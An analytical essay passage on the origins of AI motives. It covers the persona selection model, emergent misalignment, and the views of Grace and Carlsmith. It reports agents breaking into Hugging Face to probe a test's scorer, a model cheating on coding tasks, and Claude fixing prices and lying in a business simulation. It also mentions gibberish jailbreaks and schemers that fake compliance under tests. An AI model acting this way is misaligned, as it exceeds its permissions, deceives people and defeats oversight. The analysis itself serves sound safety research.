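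A commenter on the essay thought the argument over alien preferences was a distraction. People's preferences overlap only partly, and he expected a superintelligent human with selfish preferences to be dangerous too.

### Characters from human writing

We learn more about a model's motives when training it in one area changes its behaviour in another. Researchers have found several cases of this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains them by what the model learned from human writing.

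A network that predicts text has to predict what people in the text will do. Marks, Lindsey and Olah gave a Claude model that had only been pretrained an unfinished story in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model had David write a lukewarm reference, which required some grasp of his ambitions and of what he owed Linda. They predict how a training example will change the Assistant, the character that later training refines, by asking what sort of character would answer that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character in every respect.

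Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. The model later expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the code mentioned neither.

We can see how this might happen by treating the model as a reader trying to work out who the Assistant is. Suppose the odds are 999 to 1 that the Assistant is a helpful programmer and not a malicious one. A helpful programmer leaves a serious security hole in one program out of 100 by mistake, and a malicious one does it in every second program. Each insecure program is therefore 50 times as likely to come from the malicious character. The probability that the Assistant is malicious starts at 0.1%. It rises to about 5% after one insecure program, 71% after two, and more than 99% after three. (A real network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, and it also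 considers other characters, such as a careless one.)

Now suppose that each user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about it. Both characters would write it, so the code isn't evidence of which one is writing, and the probability stays at 0.1%. When researchers trained a real model on the same insecure code but changed the requests to ask for it, the model didn't become malicious in general. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

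Anthropic got a similar result when it trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks. According to a summary by christophera, in *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*, the model also developed impulses towards sabotage and a desire for world domination. Less alarming traits spread similarly. A model that learned to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did around 1880.

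If training picked at random among all the motives compatible with writing insecure code, we would have no reason to expect a desire for world domination. The link between the two comes from what people have written about villains. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a language model's motives, or at least the motives it expresses, come in combinations that humans would recognise. Some of these combinations, such as a villain's, are evil, so we wouldn't want to put a model in charge of anything just because its motives were human-like.

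Human writing also contains characters who aren't human. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories about AIs that take over the world, and the model was writing as an AI. So a model could acquire an alien goal because it was trained on so much human speculation about alien goals. Tice and colleagues found that adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs made it behave better.

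Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that grew stronger when training on a narrow task made the model malicious. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* reports other patterns that control character traits. These findings suggest that narrow training can bring out a character the model had already learned from its training text. However, researchers may miss patterns that don't match human ideas, because those are harder to recognise.

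Assistants also take on human characteristics that nobody had an obvious reason to teach them. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same theory, describes Claude telling employees that it would bring them snacks "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Google's model Gemini has sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to play worse when it did, so a developer who rewarded only good play would be unlikely to have chosen this trait.

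Other behaviour fits less well. Models have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. One Claude model worked out privately that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was wrong, and then apologised and said it was right. Strings of near-gibberish can make some models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues suggest that in these cases the network is trying to play a sensible character and doing it badly, like an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water. This may be true, but if human-like behaviour counts as evidence for the theory and strange behaviour counts as a failed attempt to be human-like, the theory may be able to explain any behaviour. Barnett and colleagues find the same problem in Yudkowsky and Soares.

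Marks and colleagues make one prediction that could fail, which is that dangerous behaviour will have familiar causes, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. A model that competently pursued a goal no person or fictional character has ever had would be strong evidence against their theory. They say they don't know how complete the theory is, and they haven't ruled out the Shoggoth view. More training by reinforcement learning could also change how much the character matters.

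### How different is too different?

We may be able to make a useful prediction without knowing exactly what an AI wants, if we can judge how much its motives will differ from ours and how much difference is safe. We need the second judgment because human-like characters can be dangerous, and an AI with strange motives may not be.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that human values differ between people, and that one person could reach different values by thinking matters over in a different order. If an AI's values fall within the range of human ones, a future it controls should be no worse on average than one controlled by some other human. Agents with a wider range of values also behave acceptably because it is in their interest. Most people with bad intentions rarely do anything terrible, since they would suffer for it, although Grace thinks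 such deterrence works less well on more capable agents.

Grace then asks how far an AI's values are likely to be from ours. An AI that learns values from examples will make errors because it sees only a limited number of them. In many kinds of estimation, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 100 times as much data would cut it to a tenth. People also learn some of their values from examples, and developers can give an AI far more of them than any child sees. She compares this to programs that generate pictures of faces. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile by imagining an AI that lacks one human value, but these programs hardly ever leave out a nose. A child drawing a face from memory might leave one out, and someone listing human values might likewise miss a value.

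The analogy works best for an AI's knowledge of our values, but an AI can know our values without acting on them. Grace acknowledges that if training produced a schemer, its real goals could be arbitrarily far from ours. More examples would only make it better at pretending to share our goals.

An AI's time horizon also matters. Someone who cares only about winning her current chess game won't spend the afternoon raising money for better chess lessons. Suppose an AI values each day 1% less than the day before. A benefit that arrives in a year is then worth only 2.6% of the same benefit today, and one that arrives in ten years is worth practically nothing. Such an AI would have little reason to start a decades-long plan to control the world. By contrast, the robot in the earlier example avoided shutdown because it cared about its average reward over unlimited time.

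Grace also doubts that AIs will pursue any goal as single-mindedly as the mathematical models assume. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It would keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and it would have no reason to take over the neighbourhood. She suggests that most economic demand might be for systems like this, or for ones that turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything in the world. Since 2022, companies have increasingly sold agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so her argument applies to fewer of today's systems.

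Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Carlsmith isn't sure that AIs will have alien motives. Evolution couldn't have given our ancestors a direct desire to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, however, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, so later training can use these human concepts. He also says that when AIs had deceived people, hidden their abilities or resisted shutdown, they mostly did so for reasons humans could understand, such as finishing a task or preventing harm. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal.

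He still thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current AIs would prove strange if we understood them properly. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, tested AIs for scheming and published private reasoning the AIs produced in those tests. Some of it gave him the feeling of a "strange, alien mind".

His main argument is that an AI can have strange motives and still be safe, depending on the job we give it. If we wanted an AI to run the universe forever and never accept correction, its values would have to be almost exactly right. He thinks we should instead build AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power. Such an AI needs a reliable dislike of certain actions, much as an honest person won't steal even for a good cause, but it doesn't need to share our hopes for the distant future. Similarly, image classifiers don't process pictures quite as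 we do, and someone can design images that fool them but not us, yet they are reliable enough for many real uses.

How reliable an AI must be depends on how often it could do something terrible. If it wrongly takes such an opportunity one time in a million, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.1% over 1,000 opportunities and about 63% over a million. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a million does very little harm, so its record doesn't show that an AI with the same error rate would be safe.

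Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave in new situations. An AI that also has long-term goals might look for a route to them that its dislikes don't happen to cover. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange AIs that are smarter than we are to refuse power, and wants to use the earlier ones mainly to find something better. (He was about to take a job at Anthropic, but said that he was speaking only for himself.)

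### AI behaviour in 2026

In August 2026, METR investigated why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

This fits Karpathy's account best, because he had described an urge to guess what lies behind a task and collect the reward, which is very close to an interest in the scorer. If goals were drawn at random, we would have some reason to expect agents to gain access to other computers, since access is useful for many purposes, but no reason to expect them to care about a scorer.

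The agents' motive also makes sense as human behaviour. A student might break into a teacher's office to find out how she grades exams, so Marks and colleagues can explain the case too. But they could have explained a break-in out of greed or spite just as easily, so the case is weaker evidence for their theory than for Karpathy's.

Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly say that nobody at OpenAI wanted agents that attack other organisations. The case supports their claim that developers don't reliably get what they want from training, but not the claim that the result will be alien, because people can easily understand an interest in scoring well and trace it to the way AIs learn.

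The attack also shows that short-term goals don't make an agent safe. An agent that cares only about today's test has no reason to plan a takeover that would last decades, but it may have a reason to break into a computer today. These agents did not turn down the dangerous option, which is what matters by Carlsmith's standard.

Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise its profit. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. Plenty of human traders have done both. We can't tell from this whether Claude was playing a ruthless trader or had learned to do whatever raises the number it has to maximise, because either would lead to the same conduct.

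Developers could try to distinguish between such explanations by giving an AI its top score in advance. If it wanted only the score, it would have no further reason to cheat. An AI with the character of an ambitious villain would probably keep cheating, and so would one that wanted money or computer access for some unrelated purpose. The test wouldn't expose a schemer that understood what the developers were doing, because it could stop cheating for a while to look satisfied.
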